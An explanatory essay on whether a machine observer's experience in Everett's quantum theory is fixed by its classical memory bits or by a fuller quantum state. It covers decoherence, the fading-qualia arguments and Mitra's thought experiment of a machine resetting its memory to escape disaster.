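# What fixes a machine observer's experience: its classical memory or the full quantum state

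## Three physical descriptions of a machine that observes

A machine observer is a device that measures something, stores the result in a memory and can act on it. Engineers describe such a device by the bits in that memory. Physicists can also describe it by a quantum state, the mathematical object used to make predictions in quantum mechanics. A complete quantum state covers every atom in the device and everything those atoms have interacted with. In classical physics the two descriptions agree, since the bits are just a coarse summary of what the atoms are doing. They can conflict in quantum mechanics, because after a measurement the machine and its surroundings can share one quantum state in which the memory holds two different results.

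If a machine had experiences, which description would fix what it was aware of? This question leaves open whether any machine has experiences.

The question grew out of the measurement problem. Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how a quantum state changes. When a system is left alone, its state changes smoothly and deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation. When somebody measures the system, the state jumps at random to match the result, a change called collapse. But the textbooks do not specify which interactions count as measurements, and a measuring device is made of atoms, so it should obey the Schrödinger equation too. In *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics* (1957), Hugh Everett III proposed dropping the collapse rule and treating the observer as another physical system. A theory in which the quantum state (or wave function) always follows the Schrödinger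 equation is called a no-collapse theory. Everett's is the main example, and later writers developed it into the many-worlds interpretation.

Other approaches add something to the wave function, as David Bohm's theory does with particle positions, or change the equation so that collapse becomes a physical process. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues that none of them yet reproduces more than a modest part of what unmodified quantum mechanics gets right, though he admits that the multiverse he infers from this is controversial. This report assumes only that Everett's theory is a serious contender, which matters here because in that theory a single machine ends up with several memory contents at once.

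### A memory of one bit

Take a silver atom. Its spin, a property something like rotation, gives one of two results when a device measures it along the vertical axis: up or down. Physicists write quantum states inside a bracket called a ket, so the two possibilities are |↑⟩ and |↓⟩. Quantum states can also be added together with weights, and the sum is a superposition:

0.6 |↑⟩ + 0.8 |↓⟩

The numbers 0.6 and 0.8 are amplitudes, which in general are complex numbers. Their squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1, and by the Born rule they are the probabilities of measuring "up" and "down".

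Wallace explains why a superposition of up and down can't be read as ignorance about which state the atom is really in. Suppose an atom can reach a spot on a screen through either of two slits, with amplitude 0.5 for one path and −0.5 for the other. Either path alone would give a probability of 0.25. With both slits open, the amplitudes cancel and no atom arrives at the spot. This effect, called interference, would make no sense if each atom simply took one path or the other.

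Now add a machine whose memory starts blank and which writes 0 for "up" and 1 for "down". (Strictly, it needs a second bit to flag whether it has written anything yet, but the flag ends up the same in both cases and drops out.) A machine that works properly obeys two rules:

|↑⟩|blank⟩ → |↑⟩|0⟩

|↓⟩|blank⟩ → |↓⟩|1⟩

Let |ε⟩ stand for everything else, meaning the atoms in the machine's casing, the air, the light in the room. Before the measurement the whole lot is in the state

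(0.6 |↑⟩ + 0.8 |↓⟩) |blank⟩ |ε⟩

The Schrödinger equation is linear, so it acts on each term of a sum as if the other were absent. The two rules therefore already determine what happens to the superposition:

(0.6 |↑⟩|0⟩ + 0.8 |↓⟩|1⟩) |ε⟩

The register never contains a third kind of record that reads "undecided." Wallace makes the same point about a person looking at Schrödinger's cat. The equations produce a superposition of two ordinary observer states, never an observer who definitely sees an indefinite cat.

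The atom and register are now entangled, meaning their joint state is not a product of one state for the atom and one for the register. Such a product, (a|↑⟩ + b|↓⟩)(c|0⟩ + d|1⟩), would need ac = 0.6 and bd = 0.8, so none of the four numbers could be zero. But it would also need ad = 0, because the joint state has no |↑⟩|1⟩ term.

Then the surroundings get involved. Photons and air molecules bounce off the register, currents warm the chip, and all these things end up in slightly different states depending on which bit the register holds:

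0.6 |↑⟩|0⟩|ε₀⟩ + 0.8 |↓⟩|1⟩|ε₁⟩

A shorter notation will do for most purposes. Write b for the memory configuration, the values of all the bits in the machine's memory. Sweep everything those bits do not describe, including the silver atom and the amplitude, into an environment state |E(b)⟩. The last line becomes

|0⟩|E(0)⟩ + |1⟩|E(1)⟩

Each term in the sum is a branch state, which consists of a memory configuration together with its corresponding environment. The sum is the total state. The squared length of a branch state is its Born weight, here 0.36 for the branch with 0 and 0.64 for the branch with 1. The machine's own atoms count as part of the environment, following the usual practice in physics. Lawrence (2025) notes in *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios* that when Wojciech Zurek worked out in 1981 how an environment acts on a measuring device, he allowed the environment to include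 the device's internal degrees of freedom.

### The machine without its environment

Nobody can keep track of every air molecule. Physicists who want predictions for a part of the world average over the rest, and what remains is the part's reduced state. For the silver atom and the register taken together, with everything else ignored, it is

0.36 |↑,0⟩⟨↑,0| + 0.64 |↓,1⟩⟨↓,1| + 0.48 r ( |↑,0⟩⟨↓,1| + |↓,1⟩⟨↑,0| )

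The 0.36 and 0.64 are the Born weights. The last part describes the interference between the two records, and its size depends on r, the overlap between |ε₀⟩ and |ε₁⟩ (taken here to be a real number). r is 1 if the rest of the world is the same in both branches, and 0 if it differs in a way that a perfect measurement could always detect.

A sufficiently skilled experimenter could look for interference between records by testing whether atom and register are in the equal superposition of "up, 0" and "down, 1". The test succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.48r. This is 98% before the surroundings interact with the register, and afterwards it falls towards 50%, the figure for a register that simply held 0 or 1. The fall is fast even if each passing molecule is barely disturbed. If each one leaves an overlap of 0.99, a thousand leave an overlap of about 0.00004. This process, in which information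 about a system spreads into its environment and makes interference between its alternatives unobservable in practice, is called decoherence. The total state has lost no information, and an experimenter who could gather up every molecule could in principle still bring the two branches back together.

If we describe the register alone, leaving out the silver atom as well, the interference part is zero as soon as the machine has measured. This is because the atom is up in one branch and down in the other, and those two states have no overlap. The machine's reduced state therefore consists only of 0 with weight 0.36 and 1 with weight 0.64.

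Zeh (2012), in *The role of the observer in the Everett interpretation*, warns against reading that list as a description of a machine that holds a definite bit nobody has read yet, even though it looks exactly like one. He points out that the list comes from averaging over the environment, which does not select a result. If a biased coin had picked the bit, the machine would have the same reduced state, but the world would contain one record instead of the two it contains without collapse.

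The phrase "the machine's full quantum state" therefore has no single meaning. Because the machine is entangled, it has no state of its own in the ordinary sense. Saunders (2021) points out in *The Everett Interpretation: Structure* that when an atom and an apparatus are entangled, neither can be assigned a unique pure state (one that a single ket describes).

 

Someone who says that experience depends on the full quantum state might therefore be making one of three very different claims. They might mean the reduced state, which lists both results; the branch state, which contains one result and all the atoms that go with it; or the total state, which contains everything.

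### Everett's automaton

Everett had no outside observer to whom he could apply a collapse rule, so he had to build observers inside the theory. He models them as automatic machines with sensors and a recording device, whose behaviour depends on both what they currently sense and what they have stored. He also assumes that the machine immediately records its current sensory data and its own configuration, so its actions at any instant depend only on the contents of its memory, which contains all of its relevant experience.

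His notation follows the same idea. He writes the state of an observer as ψ with the memory contents in square brackets, ψ[A, B, …, C], in the order in which the machine recorded them. The brackets can stand for holes in a paper tape, marks on a magnetic reel, relay settings or "even configurations of brain cells". After one measurement the silver-atom machine is in the superposition

0.6 |↑⟩ψ[0] + 0.8 |↓⟩ψ[1]

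and if it measures the same atom again, in

0.6 |↑⟩ψ[0,0] + 0.8 |↓⟩ψ[1,1]

The two entries agree in each term. According to its memory, the machine found the atom in a definite state and then found it in the same state again, as if the first measurement had collapsed it.

If the machine measures a fresh atom each time, the weights multiply, so the memory [0,1,1] has weight 0.36 × 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.15. After many atoms, most possible memory sequences contain roughly half zeros, but nearly all the Born weight belongs to sequences with about 36% zeros, the textbook figure. Everett therefore needs a reason to use weights instead of counting sequences. He argues that the measure of a group of branches should equal the sum of the measures of its members. Two perpendicular branch states of length 0.6 and 0.8 combine into a state of length 1. Their lengths add up to 1.4 and their squared lengths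 to 1, and only squared lengths meet Everett's requirement in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everett’s Relative-State Formulation of Quantum Mechanics*, this argument yields probabilities only with a further assumption that ties the weights to what an observer should expect.

Everett holds that one may say "the machine is aware of A" when its memory represents A, because its future behaviour will then be based on A. This behavioural criterion justifies a way of speaking but does not settle whether the machine feels anything. Jeffrey Barrett, in his notes to Everett's paper, stresses that the observers are purely physical and that Everett deduces facts about physical records. The stipulation about recording also matters, because a real robot does not log the temperature of its processor atom by atom, and if that temperature affects its timing, its behaviour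 depends on something outside its memory.

The symbol contains both the bracket and ψ, which is a quantum state. A great many quantum states of the machine's atoms are compatible with the same bracket. Everett infers the machine's experience from the bracket.

Everett connects the two halves through what he calls relative states. Given a state for one part of an entangled system, the total state determines a unique state for the rest. The rest of the world is in |E(0)⟩ relative to the register holding 0, and in |E(1)⟩ relative to the register holding 1. He thinks it is meaningless to ask what state the register is in on its own.

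Nothing in this recipe singles out 0 and 1. Write |+⟩ and |−⟩ for the sum and the difference of |0⟩ and |1⟩, each divided by √2. The total state is then equally well

|+⟩ (|E(0)⟩ + |E(1)⟩)/√2 + |−⟩ (|E(0)⟩ − |E(1)⟩)/√2

and neither term contains a definite bit. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, Everett was content with this: to account for a record he needed only some way of dividing up the total state in which it appears. Zeh asks for more and gets it from decoherence. Interactions with the surroundings leave a stored 0 or 1 intact, while they quickly entangle a register in |+⟩ with its environment. Anyone who wants branch states to be objective features of the world has to lean on this, and it holds only approximately.

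The physicist Bryce DeWitt objected in a 1957 letter that he could testify from introspection that he did not branch. Everett replied that the theory predicts this testimony. Each branch evolves as if the others were absent, so the register in the 0 branch never records that a 1 branch also exists. But Everett insisted that other branches remain detectable in principle through interference, so they are not a superfluous part of the theory.

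### What awareness could depend on

John von Neumann, who gave the collapse rule its standard mathematical form, held that science must be able to pair every subjective perception with an equivalent physical process, a principle he called psycho-physical parallelism. Everett endorsed it in his long thesis, published in Everett, Wheeler and colleagues (1973), *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, and concluded that we must be able to conceive of mechanical devices that we would call observers. Zeh points out that collapse gave von Neumann's observer a definite physical state to pair with a definite perception, and that without collapse an entangled observer has no such state.

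Philosophers now usually frame the issue as one of supervenience. Experience supervenes on a physical description if experience cannot differ unless that description differs. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels because the picture cannot change unless some pixel changes. The reverse need not hold, since one pixel can change without anybody seeing a different picture.

The least detailed description is the memory configuration. If it fixes experience, a machine whose register holds 0 has the experience that goes with 0, whatever its atoms are doing. Functionalism, the view that causal or computational organisation fixes mental states whatever the material, lends some support to this option. But a 0 by itself has no such organisation (a 0 printed on paper does nothing), so a functionalist has to take the machine's program as given and let only the bits vary. The physicist Saibal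 Mitra bases one of his arguments on a related assumption, that an observer's experience corresponds to a classical state.

The branch state also includes the atoms. Someone who thinks the physical material of a brain or chip matters to experience, as well as the computation, will want to count at least part of this state among the things that fix experience. Zeh treats the observer's state as one factor of the branch state and leaves open exactly where the carrier of consciousness lies. He expects that consciousness, unlike controllable information, will ultimately need a quantum description or an entirely new one, but he gives no argument for this.

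The total state is appealing because Everett's theory treats it as the basic physical thing, while the parts have states only relative to one another. But the same total state goes with both a register that holds 0 and a register that holds 1. It can therefore fix the full set of experiences, one for each branch, but it cannot by itself determine which one the machine that reads 0 has. If the entire superposition instead has a single experience, it is unclear what that experience would be of.

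The table takes the machine in the branch where the register holds 0 and lists what happens to each description under four changes.

| Change | Memory configuration | Branch state | Total state |
|---|---|---|---|
| An atom in the casing sits somewhere else | same | different | different |
| In the 1 branch, a visitor switches off the lights | same | same | different |
| The plus sign between the branches becomes a minus | same | same | different |
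| Nothing physical changes, but we consider the 1 branch instead | different | different | same |

None of these changes affects the register's reduced state, which is sensitive only to the bits and their weights.

The memory configuration is part of the branch state, so if experience supervenes on the memory configuration, it also supervenes on the branch state. The dispute is over how much of the description one can leave out. A defender of the branch state has to make it plausible that two machines with the same bits, running the same program, could differ in experience because their atoms or surroundings differ, while a defender of memory has to explain why no such difference could matter.

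Even the one-bit machine has more branches than its notation shows. Wallace argues that the number of branches has no definite value and that a description yielding 100 at one scale can yield 10,000 at a finer one. The environment |E(1)⟩ will be a superposition of many surroundings. If an electron in a lamp next door both does and does not make the light flicker, then on Wallace's way of dividing branches, the machine that has recorded 1 is in at least two worlds, even though it has a single memory configuration.

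## The case that memory alone fixes experience

Saibal Mitra's *Changing the past by forgetting* (2009) gives the sharpest statement of the claim that only the memory configuration matters. Mitra assumes that a finite amount of classical information can describe every state an observer might subjectively find herself in, much as a list of zeros and ones describes the state of a computer. A full quantum description of the observer would take far more information, and he counts all the extra information as part of the rest of the universe.

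Mitra writes the state of the universe as Σ|Oₙ⟩|Uₙ⟩, where |Oₙ⟩ is a macrostate of the observer (a large-scale state that ignores individual atoms) and |Uₙ⟩ is everything else. This is the usual sum of branch states Σ|b⟩|E(b)⟩ in different notation, but he also assumes that b determines what the observer is conscious of. A machine with 20 bits of memory would then have at most 2²⁰ possible experiences, about a million, although its atoms have a continuum of quantum states. Mitra accepts that decoherence may already have changed the observer's exact wave function, but he thinks it unreasonable to suppose that her macrostate, and with it her consciousness, must have changed too.

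This claim is stronger than Everett needed. *Everett's Theory of the Universal Wave Function* (2020), a recent exposition, describes the observer's subjective experience as "related to" the contents of memory, so experience could also depend on other things.

Mitra uses the assumption to draw conclusions about machines that reset their memories, but he doesn't argue for it. The natural argument runs like this:

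1. A system's experience depends only on its computational organisation.
2. A digital machine's computation consists of changes in its bits.
3. Decoherence makes those bits behave classically from one step of the computation to the next.
4. So physical detail finer than the bits makes no difference to the machine's experience.

The claim about bits is close to a definition of a digital machine. In a chip, any voltage within a certain range counts as a 0, and each logic gate pulls its output back towards a standard value. The next set of bits therefore depends on the current set and hardly at all on where in the range each voltage sits. Some philosophers deny that a physical state ever settles which computation is running, but the argument assumes that it does. The claims about organisation and decoherence need more defence.

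### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organisational invariance, on which, if a system has experiences, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experiences. Specifying this organisation means listing the system's components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin could have your functional organisation without having your experience.

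Chalmers starts by supposing the opposite, that a silicon copy of someone's brain would have no experience at all. He then imagines replacing the person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same local job. At some point in the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron makes the difference between rich experience and none, and Chalmers finds no such brute discontinuity anywhere else in nature. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series, watching a basketball game, sees tepid pink where the original person saw bright red. This person still praises the bright red uniforms and makes every judgement the original made, because the organisation is the same. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that a rational, conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience.

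A variant of the argument concerns copies that are conscious but see blue where the original sees red. Somewhere in the series between original and copy, two systems must differ in no more than a tenth of their parts and yet differ noticeably in experience. If the first system had the silicon version of that tenth as a backup circuit, with a switch between the two, each flip would turn red into blue or back "before my eyes", and the subject could never notice.

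Chalmers's remark about ordinary brains is the part of his argument most useful to Mitra's assumption. The molecules in a neuron constantly move and change while the neuron keeps functioning. If experience depended on such details, ours might be changing constantly without our knowledge. The same argument applies to a chip, where voltages fluctuate without flipping any bit.

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) makes the main recent objection. Suppose consciousness is a pattern of activity in a brain, and it is vague how much of the matter has to be neural for something to count as a brain. Then it is indeterminate whether the person halfway along the series has the original vivid experience, and they determinately have no other experience, such as a faded one. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose parts somebody gradually replaces with gold. At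 some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but the statue never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

The reply needs a second assumption, because the surgeon might replace all the visual neurons first. The person would then seem to lose sight without noticing, while still hearing. Mogensen answers that the parts of a conscious brain state may be conscious only as parts of the whole, so no separate experience of sound would remain. Both assumptions are controversial, and Chalmers doubts that consciousness has borderline cases.

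Even if Mogensen is right, his reply gives little support to the view that atomic detail matters to a machine's experience. It defends the view that only biological tissue is conscious, and on that view a silicon machine has no experience for its bits or atoms to fix. If the machine does have experiences, we need a reason to think they change when an atom in the chip moves. Vagueness about what counts as a brain doesn't provide one, because the chip is just as much a chip after the atom moves.

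I think the weaker point is Chalmers's principle that a rational subject who is paying attention can notice any significant change in her experience.

A machine can notice something only if some bit changes, so applying the principle to a machine comes close to assuming what it should help to prove. Chalmers presents the principle as an empirical regularity, but the evidence consists of people's reports and judgements, which depend on functional organisation. He says himself that performing the switching experiment would be pointless, since the subject is bound to report that nothing happened. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block similarly objects that, in the fading case, Chalmers begs the question when he infers from sameness of organisation that the halfway person's introspection is working properly. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998)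 goes further and maintains that the gap in the switching argument cannot be closed.

That leaves a plausibility argument, and Chalmers claims no more for it. Anyone who ties a machine's experience to its atoms has to accept experiences that come and go without affecting what the machine thinks, stores or does. This counts against the view but doesn't make it contradictory.

### Why the bits behave classically

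In an isolated quantum memory, the bit values and their weights don't determine what happens next. The register states |+⟩ and |−⟩, the sum and the difference of |0⟩ and |1⟩, both give 0 and 1 equal weight. But the Hadamard gate, a standard operation in quantum computing, turns |+⟩ into |0⟩ and |−⟩ into |1⟩, so the next bit depends on the sign between the terms.

Now let the environment record the bit first, so that the state becomes

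(|0⟩|ε₀⟩ ± |1⟩|ε₁⟩)/√2

with no overlap between |ε₀⟩ and |ε₁⟩. The same gate then gives 0 or 1 with probability one half each, whichever the sign. As long as nobody brings the environment states back together, the sign has no effect on anything the machine does. Decoherence thus makes it possible to describe the machine's computation in terms of bits alone, with some randomness where a branch splits.

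The environment leaves a stored 0 or 1 intact but not a |+⟩, and Wojciech Zurek calls this selection of stable states einselection. The environment also ends up with many copies of the bit, so several observers can read it from scattered light without disturbing the register. In *Relative States and the Environment* (2007), Zurek assigns "relatively objective existence" to states with such widespread records, and he calls this view the existential interpretation. The review *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics* explains that the view's criterion for the reality of a state is that someone can find out what the state is without disturbing it.

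In *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical*, Zurek argues that decoherence prevents superpositions of an observer's distinct memory states from surviving, and that these states label the branches of Everett's universe. He still held this view in *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022), where he writes, "What the observer knows is inseparable from what the observer is". He describes memory there as part of an identity tag for the observer, which is slightly weaker than Mitra's assumption.

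Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly decoherence acts in the brain in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick, so a superposition of firing and not firing puts all of these ions on both sides at once. A single collision can locate an ion to within about 0.03 nanometres, far less than the thickness of the membrane. With one ion, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million, it lasts about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, because a collision with any one of them can reveal whether the neuron fired.

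| Superposition | Source of decoherence | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | collisions with ions | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Neuron firing and not firing | collisions with water molecules | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Neuron firing and not firing | electric forces from nearby ions | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Excitation in a microtubule | electric forces from a distant ion | 10⁻¹³ |

A neuron takes between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ seconds to fire, so even the slowest of the neuronal processes in the table is about 10¹⁵ times faster. Tegmark gives no figure for a computer chip, but he calls the memory contents of an ordinary digital computer another example of a "hyper-classical" system. The only quantum-mechanical feature of the equations for such a system is some randomness, but the equations may look nothing like the classical mechanics of its parts.

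The figure for microtubules is disputed. Microtubules are hollow protein tubes inside cells, and Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that they act as quantum computers and that consciousness depends on this. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree with Tegmark that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, but say the Penrose–Hameroff theory never used them. They object that he analysed the wrong superposition in the microtubules, because he assumed a separation of 24 nanometres, the diameter of the tube, while the theory only requires atomic nuclei to shift by about their own width, some ten million times less. With the smaller separation, and corrections for the electrical properties of the protein and its surroundings, they get a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Most of the difference from Tegmark's figure comes from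 the separation, since decoherence time in his formula is inversely proportional to it. If a gel around the microtubules keeps disturbances away, they get 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, which is long enough to matter for brain activity.

They also point out that Tegmark's formula makes decoherence faster as the temperature falls, contrary to experience. But they acknowledge that their own corrected version does the same, which is a reason to doubt both microtubule estimates. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, find the Penrose-Hameroff model incompatible with decoherence, but they reject Tegmark's broader conclusion that decoherence rules out a quantum brain.

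Long-lived quantum coherence in microtubules would be a reason to doubt that neuron firing is the whole basis of human experience, but this argument mostly does not apply to a digital machine. An ordinary chip has no known counterpart to such coherence, and its designers work to ensure that only the bits affect the output.

### From stable records to experience

Even if the bits are stable and classical, with copies all over the environment, experience may also depend on something else. Zurek comes close to concluding that it doesn't in *Quantum Darwinism, Classical Reality, and the Randomness of Quantum Jumps* (2014), where he says that local observers cannot probe the global state vector and "hence, cannot perceive" it. But an observer's experience can depend on things she cannot perceive. Nobody can perceive the potassium concentration in their own neurons, yet a change in it can change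 what they feel. A functionalist will reply that potassium matters only because it affects how neurons fire. That may well be true, but the reply relies on organisational invariance, not decoherence.

Hagan and colleagues make a related objection to Tegmark, who divides the world into a subject, an object and an environment. His subject consists only of the degrees of freedom associated with an observer's perceptions, so most of her brain belongs to the environment. He illustrates the subject's states with neutral, happy and sad faces. When Hagan and colleagues replace the faces with arrows, his formula describes two correlated physical systems, and nothing in it indicates that either one perceives anything. Their objection seems right. Tegmark's calculation shows that if perceptions correspond to firing patterns, the states that correspond to perceptions are classical, but it can't establish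 that perceptions do correspond to firing patterns.

A more formal argument by Simon (2009), in *Conscious observers clarify many worlds*, makes the gap easier to see. Simon uses Tegmark's decoherence times, and evidence that different experiences go with different neural activity, to argue that distinct experiences correspond to orthogonal quantum states (states with no overlap). Even if he is right, this is not enough for Mitra's assumption, which also requires many orthogonal states to share a single experience. Two branch states |0⟩|E⟩ and |0⟩|E′⟩ are orthogonal if one atom in the machine's casing sits in a clearly different place, and Simon's principle allows the machine's experience to be the same in both or different.

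Decoherence protects bits only in machines that are exposed to it. In *Decoherence, Einselection, and the Existential Interpretation (the Rough Guide)*, Zurek argues that an observer whose memory states don't interfere has to reason with ordinary probabilities, and he relies on decoherence to remove the interference. In a machine with a well-isolated quantum memory, the memory states could still interfere. The case for classical memory therefore holds for ordinary computers and brains, but perhaps not for every possible observer.

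### A disk that nobody reads

If someone copied the machine's entire memory onto a disk and put the disk in a drawer, the disk would have the same configuration b as the machine. If b alone fixed experience, the disk would also have the machine's experience.

Chalmers's principle doesn't have this consequence, because an organisation includes the rules by which the components affect one another. On the disk, no bit's next value depends on any other bit. He does think that marks on paper could be part of a conscious system, but only if somebody keeps reading and updating them in a way that preserves the causal organisation of a brain. Hagan and colleagues raise the same problem for Tegmark, who observes that books and diskettes, unlike most inanimate objects, share a good deal of information with the rest of the world. They reply that if shared information made something a subject, maps and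 road signs would have a subjective side too. Tegmark has a partial answer, since he also expects a subject to be semi-autonomous, and the contents of a diskette don't do anything on their own.

So b can fix experience only for a machine that is already running a given program on working hardware, and that hardware is part of |E(b)⟩. Experience therefore supervenes on b together with the coarse fact that the atoms described by |E(b)⟩ form a processor of a certain kind, but the atoms' exact quantum state remains irrelevant. Mitra can accept this, because he speaks of classically describable macrostates in general, and a classical description can include whether a processor works.

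A paused machine poses a further problem. If it stops for an hour between two steps, its bits and wiring stay the same throughout. If these are enough to fix experience, the machine has the same experience for the whole hour, or at least has it while nothing is being computed. If experience requires actual processing, the description has to cover a series of configurations rather than a single moment. That series is still classical, but two branches can reach the same memory state b by different routes, so experience might then differ between machines whose present memories match. Chalmers admits that his switching argument cannot exclude a dependence on history, because no switch can replace a subject's past. He still rejects the idea, because the distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the system's present physical structure.

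## A machine that erases what it has learned

Mitra uses his assumption about memory in a thought experiment where a machine tries to escape a disaster by forgetting about it. The machine backs up its memory every day. If it learns that a disaster is on the way, it resets by overwriting its memory with the last backup. It also resets from a fraction q of the memory configurations that contain no news of a disaster, selected by a pseudo-random rule (one whose output looks random but follows from the bits in memory).

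The scheme depends on these extra resets because, without them, a machine that noticed it had just been reset could infer that a disaster was coming.

### The probabilities

Write b₀ for the memory configuration in the backup. When the machine makes the backup, its branch state is |b₀⟩|E⟩, and we can set the Born weight of this state to 1. The machine then goes on observing things, and the branch splits into many. Just before some later tick of its clock, the branches fall into three groups:

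- The machine has learned of a disaster and is about to reset. These branches have total weight p.
- The machine has no news of a disaster, but the pseudo-random rule is about to trigger a reset. These have weight (1 − p)q.
- The machine has no news of a disaster and carries on. These have weight (1 − p)(1 − q).

Mitra defines q as a fraction of configurations and then uses it as a fraction of the weight. This causes no error as long as the rule does not depend on the weights.

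At the tick, every machine in the first two groups overwrites its memory with b₀. The part of the total state that contains reset machines is now

|b₀⟩ ( |E_disaster⟩ + |E_safe⟩ )

where each environment state is itself a sum over all the different memories the machines have just erased. The two terms have weights p and (1 − p)q, so the probability of a reset is

P_reset = p + (1 − p)q

and the probability that a reset machine will go on to learn of a disaster is

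P_dis = p / [p + (1 − p)q]

Suppose p = 0.001 and q = 0.1. Then P_reset is 0.001 + 0.0999, or about 0.101, and P_dis is 0.001/0.1009, or about 0.0099. By resetting, a machine that knows a disaster is coming can become one for which the chance of a disaster is about 1 in 101. The result depends heavily on q. With no random resets, P_dis is 1. With q = 0.001 it is about one half, and even if the machine resets at every tick, P_dis only falls to 0.001, the background rate.

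Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.101 × 0.0099 = 0.001, which is p again. Mitra himself points out that, from the moment of the backup, the machine is exactly as likely to end up facing a disaster as it would be if it never reset.

The formula for P_reset adds two weights, which is only correct if |E_disaster⟩ and |E_safe⟩ have no overlap. Before the reset, the branches have no overlap because their memories differ. The Schrödinger equation never changes the overlap between two states, so the branches still have none after the reset. Since both memories now contain b₀, the difference between the branches must lie in the environment, where it keeps them from interfering. The machine therefore can't destroy the old contents of its memory and can only move them into its surroundings, for example as slightly different motions of the atoms in the chip.

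To see what would go wrong otherwise, suppose erasure could make the two environments identical. Their amplitudes, about 0.032 and 0.316, would then add or cancel, and the weight of the reset machines would be anything from 0.081 to 0.121 instead of 0.101. The probabilities of all the outcomes would no longer add up to 1. (David Deutsch's proposal for a reversible measurement is different, because there the machine forgets its result by undoing the interaction that produced it, so no trace of the result remains anywhere.)

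### What a machine should expect before it resets

Someone who rejects Mitra's assumption about memory can accept all of this mathematics. The disagreement is about what a machine that has just learned of the disaster and is about to reset should expect to happen to it.

Suppose the branch state fixes the machine's experience. The reset takes |b⟩|E(b)⟩ to |b₀⟩|E′(b)⟩, and the disaster is still coming in E′(b). The machine will forget about the disaster and then face it, with probability 1. After the reset, the machine could reasonably put the odds of disaster at 0.0099, but only because it no longer knows which branch it is in.

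If memory alone fixes experience, the reset machine's experience doesn't tie it to one environment more than the other. Mitra concludes that its next observation is "not pre-determined" and that the machine can be almost sure to escape. His conclusion also requires that the matching memories make up one experience rather than two identical ones, which is a separate dispute.

| Situation at the start | Chance of facing a disaster after the reset, if the branch state fixes experience | The same chance, if memory alone does |
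|---|---|---|
| The machine has learned of a disaster and is about to reset | 1 | 0.0099 |
| The machine has no news of a disaster and is about to reset at random | 0 | 0.0099 |

Mitra describes a reset machine as ending up in a different "sector of the multiverse", although nothing physical moves between branches. He gets this result because he counts parallel universes by the observer's state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* instead defines a world as the totality of macroscopic objects in a definite, classically described state. By that definition, worlds with and without an asteroid on course to hit the Earth are distinct, whatever the machine's memory contains.

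Even people who accept Everett's theory disagree about whether an observer's future can be open in the sense Mitra needs. The total state evolves deterministically, so any uncertainty has to belong to the observer. Several philosophers have proposed accounts of this "subjective uncertainty", but the physicist Adrian Kent argued in a 2007 talk that none of them is valid. A related disagreement is whether an observer should always expect to survive an experiment that kills them in most branches. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Tegmark thinks so, while Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace hold that the observer is in the same situation as someone in a single universe governed by chance. Anyone who agrees with those three will presumably say the same about the reset machine and conclude that it should expect the disaster.

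Mitra adds up the branches at a single time, but he doesn't discuss the fact that the reset machine has the same memory it had when it made the backup. If memory alone fixes experience, the machine can't tell these two moments apart until it looks at a clock. His numbers still hold as long as the clock reads the same in the disaster branches and the safe ones, but the problem shows how much the assumption leaves out.

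### Whether decoherence has already marked the machine

An asteroid that will hit the Earth next week is already on its way. Light reflected from it has been reaching the Earth, and its gravity has been pulling very slightly on every atom in the machine. So by the time the machine makes its backup, its exact quantum state may already differ between the branches where the asteroid will hit and the branches where it will miss. If so, whether the asteroid will hit was already settled for the machine when it made the backup, and restoring the backup can't change that.

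Mitra replies that such a mark on the exact wave function needn't affect the macrostate. It would block his conclusion only if the stored memory always differed between branches with and without a disaster, long before the observer had heard anything about an asteroid.

He seems to be right about the bits, since a few stray photons won't turn a stored 0 into a 1. The asteroid's mark is part of |E(b₀)⟩, and b₀ is the same in both kinds of branch. But this reply only works for someone who already accepts that the atoms make no difference to experience. If they do, the machine was in a doomed branch or a safe one before it made the backup.

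The objection also doesn't apply to every disaster. If a radioactive atom triggers the disaster by decaying after the backup, no mark can exist at the time of the backup, and the machine starts from a single branch state that leads to both outcomes. A defender of the branch state can still give the same verdict as before, because the reset doesn't rejoin the branches once they have separated.

### Why forgetting cannot reduce the number of disasters

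People on the forum LessWrong have argued about a human version of the scheme. In the post *Magic by forgetting*, someone with a rare disease enters a blank state of mind, perhaps by meditating, and forgets about being ill. They then share this state of mind with many near-copies in parallel worlds, with, say, a thousand healthy copies for each one who is ill. The post assumes that you should reason as if you had been picked at random from everyone in exactly your state of mind, so the chance of still having the disease afterwards is about 0.001. The person must also forget that they were trying to forget, since healthy copies would have no such memory.

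A commenter replied that this is mixing, and mixing can't change the proportion of people who are ill. However many are ill at the start, the expected number of people who lose the disease equals the expected number who acquire it. The post's author came to agree, using an example of three copies, one of them ill, who all meditate. The ill copy has a 2/3 chance of being cured, and each of the two healthy copies has a 1/3 chance of becoming ill, so the expected number of cures and the expected number of new cases are both 2/3.

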